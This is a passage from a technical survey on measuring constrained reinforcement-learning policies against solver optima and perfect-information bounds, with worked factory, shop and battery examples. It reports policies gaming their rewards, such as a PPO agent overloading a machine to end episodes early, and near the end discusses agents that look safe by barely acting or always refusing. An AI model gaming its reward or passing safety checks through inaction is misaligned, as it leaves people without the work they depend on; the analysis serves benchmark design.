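For the older OR-Gym results, Hubbs and colleagues trained PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with no separate cost for constraint violations. They used the same network design for each problem, three layers of 128 units, and deliberately did little tuning. The gaps below come from their average rewards.

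| Problem | Reference | PPO's gap | Simple rule's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, one of each item | Solver optimum | 24.5% | 3.6% |
| Knapsack, several of each item | Solver optimum | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Knapsack, items arriving at random | Integer program | 41.8% | 50.7% |
| Machine packing, overloads blocked | Repeated solves | 16.4% | 26.7% |
| Machine packing, overloads allowed | Repeated solves | 136.9% | 26.7% |
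| Inventory with backlog | Planner who knows demand | 19.8% | 29.0% |
| Inventory with lost sales | Planner who knows demand | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Only the first two rows compare a policy with a certified optimum for the same deterministic problem. The simple rule, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight, beat the policy in both. Hubbs and colleagues conclude that heuristics or exact solutions are the better choice for simple deterministic problems.

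In problems with randomness, PPO usually beat the simple rule, but not a planner that re-solved the problem during the episode. In the inventory problems, a linear program that assumed average future demand and was re-solved daily came within 7.1% and 10.6% of the result of planning with demand known in advance.

PPO also benefited because the test ended on day 30 and any leftover stock was worthless. The base-stock rule in the inventory rows orders enough to bring the inventory position back up to a fixed level. It kept restocking until the end, while PPO learned to let stocks run down. Hubbs and colleagues point out that a real supply chain keeps operating after day 30, so running down stocks would be harmful there.

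The machine-packing rows show how much the treatment of a constraint can matter. With the same settings, but with overloads allowed at a penalty of 1,000, the agent learned to end the episode as soon as possible by overloading a computer, for an average reward of −1,040. Packing well for the whole day would have given a reward of about −500. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to pack will overload a computer sooner or later, and doing so immediately avoids the smaller penalties it would otherwise receive first.

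### Projecting actions onto the feasible set

Ramanujam and colleagues suggest, among other directions, enforcing hard constraints while the policy selects its action. In *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026), Helm, Doerr and colleagues do this for production planning with random demand and get much closer to the optimum, though on small problems.

Their policy has three parts. A neural network proposes a production target $z_i$ for each item. A small optimisation problem then finds the closest feasible quantities, ignoring for the moment that they must be whole numbers:

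$$\min_{x \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - z_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \quad Cx \le k .$$

Here $w_i$ are fixed weights, $b$ is the stock of components, and $k$ is the capacity of machines and other shared resources. A final step rounds the result to whole numbers.

Suppose two products each need one unit of the same component, 10 units are in stock, and the network proposes targets of 8 and 6. With equal weights, the projection reduces both by 2, to 6 and 4. If the first target rises to 9, the result changes to 6.5 and 3.5, so the network can still learn how to divide the component. If both targets rise by 1, the result stays at 6 and 4. This is the flat slope Markgraf and colleagues described, and in their tests it often made repair inside the policy worse than repair in the environment.

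Helm and colleagues answer that training can recover some of the lost information through earlier decisions. The 10 units are in stock because the policy made them earlier. With 11 in stock, the result would be 6.5 and 4.5, and the training procedure can trace that effect back to the earlier decision to make components. This doesn't work for a fixed machine capacity, which no decision can increase. The method also requires a simulator that can calculate how a small change in any decision affects total cost. The SafeOR-Gym algorithms didn't have these calculations and learned only from the rewards and violation costs they received.

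Rounding a projected plan down to whole units can waste capacity. If a limit allows two units in total and the projection gives 1.1 and 0.9, rounding down leaves 1 and 0, one unit short of the limit. Helm and colleagues round down first and then add units back one at a time, as long as the plan stays feasible and gets no further from the targets. In this example, the result is 1 and 1.

The tests covered 24 small instances, each with one component and two finished products. The instances differed in how the items shared capacity, how busy the resources were, how variable demand was, and how expensive shortages were. The reference comes from dynamic programming rather than a solver's plan. Dynamic programming computes the best action for every possible state, so no policy can do better without knowing future demand. The learned policy's average gap to this reference was 1.0%, and only one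 instance had a gap above 2%. The best possible base-stock rule had an average gap of 2.0%. The learned policy beat it in 20 of the 24 instances, with the largest advantage where capacity was tight and demand variable.

For larger networks nobody knows the optimum, so only comparisons with other methods are possible:

| Test | Compared with | Result for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 20 instances | Tuned base-stock rule | Cost up to 9.9% lower |
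| 10 items, 20 instances | Stochastic program | Cost at least 5.6% lower |
| 40 items, 20 instances | Tuned base-stock rule | Cost up to 15.3% lower; better in 15, tied in 2, worse in 3 |
| 14 items, 4 settings, based on the chip-equipment maker ASML | Best known rule | Cost 0.9% to 1.8% lower |

The stochastic program plans for a sample of possible demand paths and solves the problem again every period. In one of the hardest 10-item instances, extending its lookahead from 8 to 16 periods reduced its average cost from 609 to 542, while the learned policy's cost was 503. An even longer lookahead might have narrowed the difference, but doubling it already made the program up to six times slower. Without a proven lower bound, it is unknown how far the optimum is below 503.

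The 1.0% and OnCRPO's 32.6% come from different problems, so the difference between them can't be attributed to projection. The smaller problems have only three items and capacities of a few units per period. The policy also uses knowledge of inventory planning beyond the projection, since its network chooses base-stock levels and a standard formula turns them into production targets. When Helm and colleagues removed this structure in the ASML tests, costs rose by 4.6% to 10.1%. Plain rounding down raised them by 11.9% to 35.9%. When they kept the projection but ignored it in calculating the slopes, training broke down completely.

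The method wouldn't apply directly to most of SafeOR-Gym. Its rounding step assumes that producing less is always allowed, which is false for a generator that has to stay on for eight hours. The model also has no fixed charge for starting a run. Such a charge is the only thing that makes the three-period factory problem hard, and the slope of the cost doesn't reflect it.

Anand, Aarekol and colleagues (2025), in *CORL*, use a mixed-integer program as the policy and adjust its coefficients with reinforcement learning. In their small example, costs fell during training, but they don't report a gap to an optimum.

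## Reference values when the future is uncertain

A solver needs a value for every demand, price and failure date in its model. If these are random, researchers can run many episodes, record the values that occurred in each, and then solve each episode with its recorded values. The average of these optima is the perfect-information bound. No policy that obeys the constraints can beat this bound on average, but even the best policy may fall well short of it because a policy has to act before the values are known.

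### What foresight is worth

Suppose a shop buys a perishable product for 6 per unit and sells it for 10. Customers want either 10 or 30 units, with equal probability. The shop has to order before it knows which, and unsold stock is worthless. A planner who knew the demand would order exactly that amount and make 4 per unit, for a profit of either 40 or 120 and an average of 80.

Without that knowledge, the shop can be sure of selling only the first 10 units. Each further unit costs 6 and sells half the time, so on average it brings in 5 and loses 1. The best policy is therefore to order 10 units, which earns 40 whatever the demand. Its policy gap to the perfect-information bound is 50%, although no policy could do better.

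The difference of 40 between the bound and the best policy is the value of foresight. A policy that orders 30 units earns 20 on average, which is 60 below the bound, a gap of 75%. Missing foresight accounts for 40 of that shortfall and the bad order for the other 20, but the gap combines the two.

It takes only a few lines to prove that the bound holds for every problem of this kind. Let $\omega$ be everything random in an episode, $R(x,\omega)$ the total reward of plan $x$, and $R^*(\omega)$ the highest reward of any valid plan for that outcome. A policy $\pi$ ends up carrying out some plan $x_\pi(\omega)$, so

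$$R\big(x_\pi(\omega),\omega\big) \;\le\; \max_x R(x,\omega) = R^*(\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega .$$

Averaging both sides over all outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x_\pi(\omega),\omega)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\omega)\big].$$

This is true of every policy, including the best one. The proof assumes that the policy's plan is valid in every outcome, so it applies only when the cost budget is zero.

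The first inequality holds for each outcome separately, so the solver and the policy should face the same episodes. Otherwise luck can distort the comparison. The policy that orders 30 units earns 120 when demand is high and loses 80 when it is low. In about one of every 18 ten-episode tests, demand is high at least eight times and the policy's average matches or beats the bound of 80, although its true average is 20. A solver given the same ten demands would average at least 104.

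Foresight can also make constraints easier to satisfy. Suppose an unserved customer and a leftover unit both count as violations. A planner who knows the demand can avoid both, but a shop that must order before knowing it can't always do so. So when the data are random, finding a valid solver plan for each outcome doesn't prove that a policy can reach zero violations.

### Closer reference values

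The factory example shows how other reference values compare with the bound. Suppose demand in period 2 is 20 or 40 units with equal probability, and the factory learns which at the start of that period, before it sets production. Demand in periods 1 and 3 is still 20 and 10 units, and the factory must meet all demand. If it knew in advance that demand would be low, it would make 20, 30 and 0 units at a cost of 110. If it knew demand would be high, it would make 30, 40 and 0 units at a cost of 120. The average cost is 115, so the perfect-information bound is a reward of −115.

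A real policy has to choose the first quantity without knowing the future. The table is based on the assumption that the policy makes the best choices it can from period 2 on.

| Made in period 1 | Operating cost if demand is low | Operating cost if demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 150 | 130 |
| 30 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 40 | 120 | 130 | 125 |

The best policy makes 30 units and earns −120. Foresight would add only 5, and the best policy's gap is 4.3%, because the factory, unlike the shop, can adjust production after it learns the demand.

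A solver can find this optimum by solving a multistage stochastic program. The program is built on a scenario tree, which branches whenever a random quantity becomes known. The factory's tree splits in two at the start of period 2. Each branch has its own production variables for periods 2 and 3, but both share a single variable for period 1. The program minimises the average operating cost. Because the branches share the first decision, the solver can't adapt it to the demand that follows. If each branch had its own first decision, the program would separate into two ordinary planning problems and give the perfect-information bound.

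With two possible demands a day, the scenario tree for a 30-day inventory problem has about a billion paths, so researchers usually sample some of them. The optimum of a sampled tree is too high on average, because the plan is fitted to the sample. If the shop samples two demands, both are 30 a quarter of the time, and the program then orders 30 units and predicts a profit of 120. Otherwise it orders 10 and predicts 40. The predictions average 60, but the orders earn an average of 35. The true optimum of 40 lies between these averages, so both the prediction and the result of carrying out the plan are worth reporting.

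Dynamic programming, which Helm and colleagues used for their small production problems, works backwards from the last step, so the amount of computation depends on the number of states rather than the number of paths. In JuliaDecisionFocusedLearning's *Maintenance problem with resource constraint*, a test problem from a software library, two components each have three levels of wear, which makes nine joint states. At each step the operator can service either component or neither, so there are three choices. Over 80 steps, that makes 2,160 combinations of step, state and choice, which a computer evaluates almost instantly. Twenty such components would have about 3.5 billion joint states.

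Rolling-horizon planning, which re-solves the problem at every step, also works with random demand if the solver uses the latest forecast. In the factory, a planner that uses the average forecast of 30 units for period 2 makes 20 units in period 1. If demand is high, the factory needs a third run, so the average operating cost is 130. Because the planner uses no hidden information, a policy can achieve the same reward of −130.

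In OR-Gym's inventory problem, the rolling linear program came closer to the perfect-information result than PPO did, by 12.7 percentage points with backlog and 13.9 with lost sales. The linear program had no foresight either, so a lack of foresight can't explain that part of PPO's gap.

A rolling planner also depends on its forecast, and the most accurate forecast isn't always the best one to plan with. In the shop, predicting the average demand of 20 gives the smallest squared error, but ordering 20 units earns only 30. *RL-PaO* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in scheduling electricity at Osaka University, where the next day's solar output is uncertain. A learning agent supplied the solar forecast, and a solver turned it into a schedule. Rewarding the agent for low electricity costs as well as accuracy reduced the annual cost by 12% compared with a forecaster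 trained for accuracy alone. So when a learned policy beats a rolling planner, the reason may only be that the planner's forecast was poorly suited to planning.

Penalizing the planner for using foresight can also tighten the perfect-information bound. The planner still sees the whole outcome in advance, but its objective includes a penalty that averages zero for any policy without foresight. David Brown, James Smith and Peng Sun set out the theory in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2010).

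In the shop, let the planner pay $\mu$ per unit ordered when demand is 30 and receive $\mu$ per unit when demand is 10. A real shop orders the same amount either way, so the payments cancel on average and the proof above still works. The planner with foresight orders more when demand is high, so it pays more than it receives. For $\mu$ between 0 and 4, its average profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[30\,(4-\mu) + 10\,(4+\mu)\big] = 80 - 10\mu .$$

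A charge of 2 lowers the bound to 60, and a charge of 4 lowers it to 40, which is what the best policy earns. In the factory, the best charge of this simple form is 0.5 per unit made in period 1, which moves the bound from −115 to −117.5, halfway to the optimum. Brown, Smith and Sun prove that an ideal charge closes the gap, but constructing it requires the true value of every state, which is what dynamic programming would compute. In practice, researchers build the charge from approximate values. A poor approximation loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

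| Reference for the factory | Reward | Compared with the best policy | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solve with average demand | −110 | No general guarantee | One solve |
| Perfect information | −115 | Never lower | One solve per outcome |
| Perfect information with a charge | −117.5 | Never lower | One solve per outcome, plus designing the charge |
| Full scenario tree | −120 | Equal | Grows with the number of paths |
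| Dynamic programming | −120 | Equal | Grows with the number of states |
| Rolling horizon with average forecast | −130 | Never higher | One solve per step of every episode |

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, it is practical to compute both a lower and an upper bound on the optimum. If a rolling planner earns −130 and the charged bound is −117.5, the optimum lies between those values, so a learned policy that earns −135 is at least 5 and at most 17.5 below it.

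### Compressors that fail early

For the maintenance environment with random failures, Ramanujam and colleagues use a perfect-information bound as the reference, which Gurobi computes with each compressor's failure date given in advance. Each of the three compressors has only three possible failure dates (its rated limit, or one or two days earlier), which gives 27 combinations. Solving all of them would give the bound with no sampling error.

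| Algorithm | Fixed failure dates: reward | Fixed: violation cost | Random failure dates: reward | Random: violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,272.61 | 19.85 | −1,217.24 | 21.35 |
| CPO | −1,283.96 | 29.59 | −1,240.39 | 7.88 |
| OnCRPO | −1,277.08 | 25.56 | −1,244.07 | 103.21 |

The perfect-information bound can't be above −1,221.85, the optimum of the deterministic version, provided that the two versions share the same prices and demand. Earlier failures only shorten the time a compressor may run, so any schedule that is valid with random failure dates is also valid with the fixed ones. The prices and demand are probably the same, since DDPG-Lagrangian has identical scores in both versions.

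TRPO-Lagrangian's score of −1,217.24 is at least 4.61 above the bound. If the reference is right, the policy must have saved some money by breaking rules, although its violation cost is within the budget of 25. If the deterministic optimum does leave out one of the 31 days, the true bound is lower and the excess is larger. Either way, this score isn't evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian handles uncertainty well.

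All three algorithms earned more reward with random failure dates than with fixed ones, although the random version can't be easier. OnCRPO's violation cost quadrupled, which may explain its higher reward. But CPO earned 44 more while reducing its violations. Most likely, results vary this much between training runs of the same algorithm. CPO's reward is only 19 below the deterministic optimum, so a single training run can't show how much of that gap comes from not knowing the failure dates in advance.

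If the cost budget is zero and the policy can't observe the failure dates, there is a simpler and fairer reference. The policy can only find out that a compressor will last longer by running it past its earliest possible failure date, which risks a violation. A policy that never commits a violation must therefore treat every compressor as if it would fail two days early. Solving the problem once with all three limits shortened by two days gives the best such schedule. This is robust optimisation, which Feng and colleagues describe as optimising for the worst case while the constraints hold in every outcome.

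The difference between this schedule's reward and the average of the 27 solves is the value of foresight, and it shouldn't count against a learned policy. With a budget of 25, a policy might do better than the robust schedule by running a compressor longer and allowing an occasional failure.

### Home batteries with a 12-hour forecast

*Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (Henrich, Blank and colleagues, 2026) uses a perfect-information bound for batteries in 20 homes with solar panels. Every half hour for four weeks, a policy decides how much to charge or discharge. Imported electricity costs the current wholesale price, and exports earn a fixed €0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The policy receives consumption, solar output and prices up to 12 hours ahead, while Gurobi computes the bound by solving a mixed-integer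 program with the data for all four weeks.

The paper compares three learned policies. The first uses DDPG without a Lagrangian penalty. The second is a Decision Transformer, a network trained on recorded DDPG episodes to choose actions that lead to a given total cost. The third is a distilled model, a smaller network trained to copy the Decision Transformer's actions so that it can run on cheap hardware. The table gives the average electricity bill per home for the four weeks.

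| Method | Electricity bill | Policy gap | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No battery | €220.25 | 31.0% | 0% |
| DDPG | €202.43 | 20.4% | 34% |
| Decision Transformer | €201.30 | 19.8% | 36% |
| Distilled model | €200.28 | 19.2% | 38% |
| Perfect information | €168.08 | 0% | 100% |

The three learned policies differ by about €2, no more than the typical variation between training runs, so their ranking is uncertain. Each is at least €32 from the bound, a gap too large for that variation to explain.

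Battery limits can't explain the gap, because the environment and the solver use the same capacity and rule for updating the stored energy. Missing foresight probably explains part of it. At 6 p.m., a 12-hour forecast ends before sunrise or soon after it, so the policy has too little information to predict the next day's solar power or determine how empty the battery should be by then. But data for the fourth week would be of little use in the first, since the battery holds roughly one day's surplus and can charge fully in four hours. The rest of the gap comes from the policy using the available forecast badly.

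Results for individual homes help to separate the two causes:

| Home | Perfect information | No battery | DDPG | Distilled model | Distilled model's gap | Distilled model's share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €357.44 | €392.74 | €384.01 | €379.20 | 6% | 38% |
| 75 | €70.97 | €206.03 | €170.22 | €152.19 | 114% | 40% |
| 176 | €16.21 | €39.67 | €32.27 | €37.34 | 130% | 10% |

The distilled model did very well in home 20 and very badly in home 75 when judged by the policy gap, but it achieved about the same share of the possible saving in both homes. The gap is small in home 20 mainly because the battery cannot affect most of the bill.

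At home 176, however, DDPG's bill was €5 lower than the distilled model's, although both had the same 12-hour forecast. So about €5 of the distilled model's €21 shortfall can't be due to missing foresight. This figure is rough, because each bill varied by about €3 across three training runs. One possible reason for the gap is that the Decision Transformer learned from all 20 homes together, and this home's bill is by far the smallest.

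A rolling planner that solves the mixed-integer program every half hour, using the same 12 hours of data as the policies, would give a better estimate for all the homes. If its average bill were €190, at least €10 of the distilled model's €32 shortfall would be due to the learned policy and at most €22 to missing foresight. Repeating the test with 24 and 48 hours of data would show how much a longer forecast is worth.

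## What closeness to the optimum does and does not show

A benchmark measures the learning algorithm, so it helps if a solver can already find the best plan, because the policy's plan can then be compared with it. A company with a deterministic problem that Gurobi can solve should just run Gurobi rather than train a policy to come within a few percent of the optimum.

Speed can also be a reason to use a learned policy. A solver has to search again for every new instance, whereas a trained policy only runs its network once per decision. The production policy of Helm and colleagues chooses quantities for 100 items within milliseconds, more than 100,000 times faster than a multistage stochastic program. Its speed advantage over a single deterministic solve would be smaller.

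Training also takes time, between 0.12 and 13.57 hours per run in SafeOR-Gym. If training takes time $T$ and the solver takes time $t$ per instance, the policy starts to save time after about $T/t$ new instances. The table applies this to three training times reported by Ramanujam and colleagues, with two invented solve times.

| Training run | Hours | Instances to break even at 1 second per solve | Instances to break even at 10 minutes per solve |
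|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-task network, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.12 | 432 | 1 |
| Single-bus unit commitment, TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.43 | About 15,900 | 27 |
| Air separation, FOCOPS | 13.57 | About 48,900 | 82 |

A grid operator who makes one plan a day would need 44 years to make up the 4.43 hours of training time if the solver took one second per plan, but four weeks if it took ten minutes. Benchmarks that use speed to justify learning should therefore report solver time, training time and time per decision together, with the hardware used for each.

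The calculation also assumes that the trained policy works on new instances. In a deterministic SafeOR-Gym environment, a policy is trained and tested on the same instance, for which the solver has already found the best plan.

### Memorising a single instance

If a deterministic environment always starts in the same state, a policy can reach the optimum by repeating a fixed list of actions, without using its observations. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops methods for learning such lists, explains that they are much simpler to optimise because the learner needs one action per time step instead of one for every possible state. The resource-task network has three tasks and 30 periods, so its list contains 90 numbers. Ten test episodes don't help to detect this memorisation, because all ten are the same.

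In Atari games used to test reinforcement learning, a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) argues that such games don't effectively distinguish robust policies from brittle memorisation. It proposes "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that the actions in a memorised sequence no longer fit the state of the game.

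Suppose a policy for the factory has memorised the best plan and makes 20, 40 and 0 units whatever it observes. A small change to the instance is enough to expose it:

| Change to the factory | Best plan | Optimal reward | Memorised plan's reward | Units short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 0 | −110 | −110 | 0 |
| 20 units in the store at the start | 0, 40, 0 | −60 | −170 | 0 |
| Demand of 30, 20 and 10 units | 30, 30, 0 | −110 | −130 | 10 |

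Sticky actions would also expose a memorized action sequence, but they would make the environment random, and the solver's plan would then be an unfair target. If only the starting stock changes, each episode remains deterministic and has its own exact optimum.

A good score is less impressive if a policy could have reached it by memorisation, but a bad score is still a clear failure unless the environment itself prevents a good plan. In the resource-task network, a policy could have scored well by finding 90 suitable numbers, and none of the eight algorithms did.

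### Testing on held-out instances

A stronger test is to train the policy on many instances and score it on others not used in training. SafeOR-Gym keeps demand, prices and limits in editable files, so a short script can generate new instances. For unit commitment, the script might draw 1,300 daily demand curves, with 1,000 for training, 100 for choosing settings and 200 for the final test. Only the 300 curves not used for training need a solver optimum, which would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

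The policy must be able to observe whatever varies. In the resource-task network, the observation leaves out utility prices, so if the script varied them, even a perfect learning algorithm couldn't adapt.

Some randomly generated instances will have no valid plan. The solver will identify these, and researchers should report how many they removed, because a script that often produces impossible instances probably also produces many that are barely possible.

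The comparison should include the single list of actions that does best on the training instances. If the learned policy does hardly better than this list on the test set, it is making little use of its observations. Dividing the total shortfall by the total of the optima gives a safer overall score than averaging percentages, since one instance with a small optimum can dominate an average. For example, the memorised plan has a gap of 183% in the factory with 20 units in stock. The share of instances with violations and the result on the worst instance should appear next to the overall score.

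*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trains a language model to write scheduling programs and tests them on 3,000 unseen problems of assigning jobs to machines. The programs passed 99.3% of the tests, and their mean gap of 6.12% beat simple rules such as doing the shortest job first, but not Google's OR-Tools. The gap is measured against the best result from a set of solvers, with no proven bound, so the gap to the true optimum could be larger.

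Held-out instances generated by the same script as the training instances still resemble them. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) build control tasks with known optima in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* and warn that using such tasks as narrow leaderboards could encourage overfitting to the generated families. A second test set could contain something the script never produces, such as a day when one generator is out of service.

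### Instances too large to solve

Learned policies would be most useful where solvers fail, but the tested SafeOR-Gym instances have only three compressors or five generators. Good results at that size may not carry over to a grid with hundreds of generators.

An unfinished solve can still help, because the optimum lies between the proven bound $z_D$ and the cost $z_P$ of the solver's best plan. If a policy breaks no constraints and has an operating cost of $C$, and all costs are positive, then

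$$\frac{C - z_P}{z_P} \;\le\; \text{policy gap} \;\le\; \frac{C - z_D}{z_D} .$$

If the left side is negative, the policy has beaten the solver's plan, and the lower limit is zero. Here are three possible outcomes for a policy that costs 1,100:

| Solver's plan | Proven bound | Solver gap | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,030 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 6.8% to 10% |
| 1,400 | 1,000 | 28.6% | 0% to 10% |
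| 1,400 | 700 | 50% | 0% to 57% |

In the second row, the solver gap is almost ten times that in the first, yet the policy is still certain to be within 10% of the optimum. Proving this requires only a good bound, whereas a good plan is enough to prove that a policy is bad. The policy's plan is also the new best known plan for the instance in the second row, with a cost of 1,100, which reduces the solver gap to 9.1%.

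Testing at several sizes shows whether performance gets worse as instances grow. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025), which applies learning to the automatic design of controllers, trains on a small instance and saves copies of the policy during training. It then picks the copy that solves the most medium-sized instances and uses it on the largest. For unit commitment, researchers could train with 5 generators, select with 10 and 20, and test with 50. That would require a network that accepts inputs of any size. If the gap to the optimum doubled each time the number of generators doubled, a small gap at 5 generators would not imply a small gap at 500.

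Ouerdane and colleagues avoid the size limit by choosing the answer first. They pick a policy $\pi$ and a function $V(s)$ for the total future cost from each state $s$, then construct an environment in which both are optimal. The proof uses the quantity

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s),$$

where $c$ is the operating cost of action $a$, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later costs. This is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. If it is zero for the chosen policy's action and never negative for any other, then under standard technical conditions no policy can do better. Anyone can check this without solving the problem. However, the tasks Ouerdane and colleagues build involve robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors, and the method would need considerable further work to produce a realistic plant schedule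 with on/off decisions.

### Tuning, scaling and the action interface

A large policy gap may be due to the settings, the reward scale or the action interface rather than the algorithm. In *CRAX*, a fast suite of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) lowered a PPO setting, which limits how far one update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a task of pushing a block to a goal, this raised the rewards of three constrained algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They overtook FOCOPS, so a ranking based on the old setting would have put the wrong algorithm first.

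Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two random seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it only slowly. The training times for SafeOR-Gym add up to about 209 hours for one run of every algorithm on every environment. Five runs of each would therefore take about 44 days on one machine, which is feasible if several machines share the work.

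Reward scale matters because constrained algorithms have to balance reward against violation cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested fixed penalties per unit of violation cost on five tasks to find the largest that preserved at least 75% of the reward. It was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. SafeOR-Gym's rewards vary far more, with an optimum over 700 times larger in single-bus unit commitment than in expansion planning. Unless the software rescales the rewards, the same rule for adjusting the penalty is unlikely to suit both problems.

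Changing one thing at a time can separate these causes:

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Try the same number of settings for each algorithm, with five seeds each | Some settings give a much smaller gap |
| Reward scale | Divide every reward by 1,000 | The policy gap changes |
| Violation scale | Multiply the violation cost and the budget by 10 | The policy gap or the share of budget used changes |
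| Action interface | Change the rounding, or add a separate on/off output | The same algorithm gets a smaller gap |
| Constraint handling | Train without the violation signal | The reward rises sharply |

Rescaling the reward, or the violation cost and budget together, doesn't change which policy is best, so an ideal algorithm would produce the same policy. The action interface can matter as much as the algorithm, as Helm and colleagues found when they tried plain rounding down. If the gap to the optimum remains after all these changes, the algorithm is the most likely cause.

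### Violations during training

A policy with a perfect final score may have violated constraints thousands of times during training. In single-bus unit commitment, CPO, OnCRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS took about 100 training epochs to reduce their violations. Each epoch had 100 one-day episodes, so this was equivalent to about 27 years of operation, which makes training this way on a real grid impossible.

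*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) scores the whole of learning with two totals. If $R_k$ is the expected reward of the policy in episode $k$, $\bar{c}_{k,t}$ its average violation cost at step $t$ and $d_t$ the limit for that step, they are

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R^* - R_k\big), \qquad \text{Violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\; \bar{c}_{k,t} - d_t\big).$$

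The second total counts only excesses, so a cautious step can't offset a dangerous one. Calculating regret requires the reward $R^*$ of the best safe policy, which for a planning problem is the reference optimum.

Suppose two algorithms both end with the factory's best plan, and so have identical final scores. During its first 100 episodes, the first algorithm runs the machine every period and earns −150 per episode, for a total regret of 4,000 and no violations. The second makes 20, 30 and 0 units in each episode, which earns −100 but leaves 10 units unserved. Over its first 100 episodes, its regret is −1,000 and its violations total 1,000. A customer would have accepted only the first algorithm's behavior during those episodes.

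A safety filter, a form of action repair, can prevent such violations. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable reward. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed. In the paper's tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered policies committed no violations during training and earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

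Action repair that checks only the current step can allow actions that make a later failure unavoidable. In the earlier example with demand of 20, 40 and 50 units, making 20 units in the first period breaks no rule yet but guarantees a later shortage, so a perfect filter would require at least 30. A solver could enforce this by testing, before each action, whether the action leaves a valid plan for the remaining periods. This requires a complete description of what counts as failure.

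### Limits that nobody wrote down

The solver's model, the violation cost and the filter contain only the rules somebody wrote down. A high score shows that a policy obeys those rules, but the owner may also care about rules that were left out.

Suppose the factory's owner wants at least 10 units in the store at the end of every period, in case the machine breaks down, but never told the modeller. The benchmark's optimal plan of 20, 40 and 0 units leaves the store empty after periods 1 and 3. The best plan that meets the owner's requirement is to make 30, 40 and 0 units, but it costs 140, so its policy gap on the benchmark would be 27%. When a rule is missing from the model, a policy can get closer to the reference optimum by breaking that rule.

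The same thing happens with robots. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tests robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Definitions of success often leave out contact force, or whether the robot knocks over nearby objects. On LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time, but their safety still differed. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The paper suggests that where every policy succeeds through unsafe contact, the task specification may need fixing rather than the policy.

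Researchers could use planning problems to study missing rules by leaving one rule out of training and then scoring the policy on it. Solving the model with and without the rule would show how much breaking it is worth, which is 30 for the reserve rule in the factory example. But a policy with no information about the rule can obey it only by luck or general caution. To test whether a policy can discover the rule, researchers would need to include some clues in the training data, such as plans that the owner had rejected.

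### AI systems without a computable optimum

Much of AI safety concerns behaviour that nobody can express as equations. No solver can compute the best way to handle someone's email, and many of the limits on what an assistant should do with it are unwritten. SafeOR-Gym also trains a new network for each problem, so its scores are weak evidence about agents based on large language models. An algorithm that can't follow a handful of written rules in a fully specified simulator is a poor candidate for harder settings, but one that can may still fail when the rules are vague.

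Scores on safety tests for language-model agents are also hard to interpret. Wang, Han and Shang (2026) examined four such tests in *Safety, or Just Capability?* One, R-Judge, measures how well a model judges whether an agent behaved safely. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Three of the tests also ranked the same 18 models differently. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were compared.

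A system can also look safe by doing very little. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added signals from an image-and-text model to a constrained driving policy. On the hardest roads, the share of episodes that ended in catastrophe fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the new policy had no violation cost and very little reward in 28.6% of its episodes, compared with 5.2% for the standard policy. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from barely driving. In a planning problem, the policy gap reveals this kind of poor performance, as it did for P3O's policy in unit commitment, which had no violations but was expensive.

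Agent benchmarks often lack such a check. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour measure only safety. Adding a score for useful work or publishing the score of an agent that always refuses would make passive agents easier to spot. If a skilled person completed each task safely, that would prove that safe success is possible, as the solver's plan does. But without an equivalent of the solver's bound, nobody could tell how much better than that person an agent might do.
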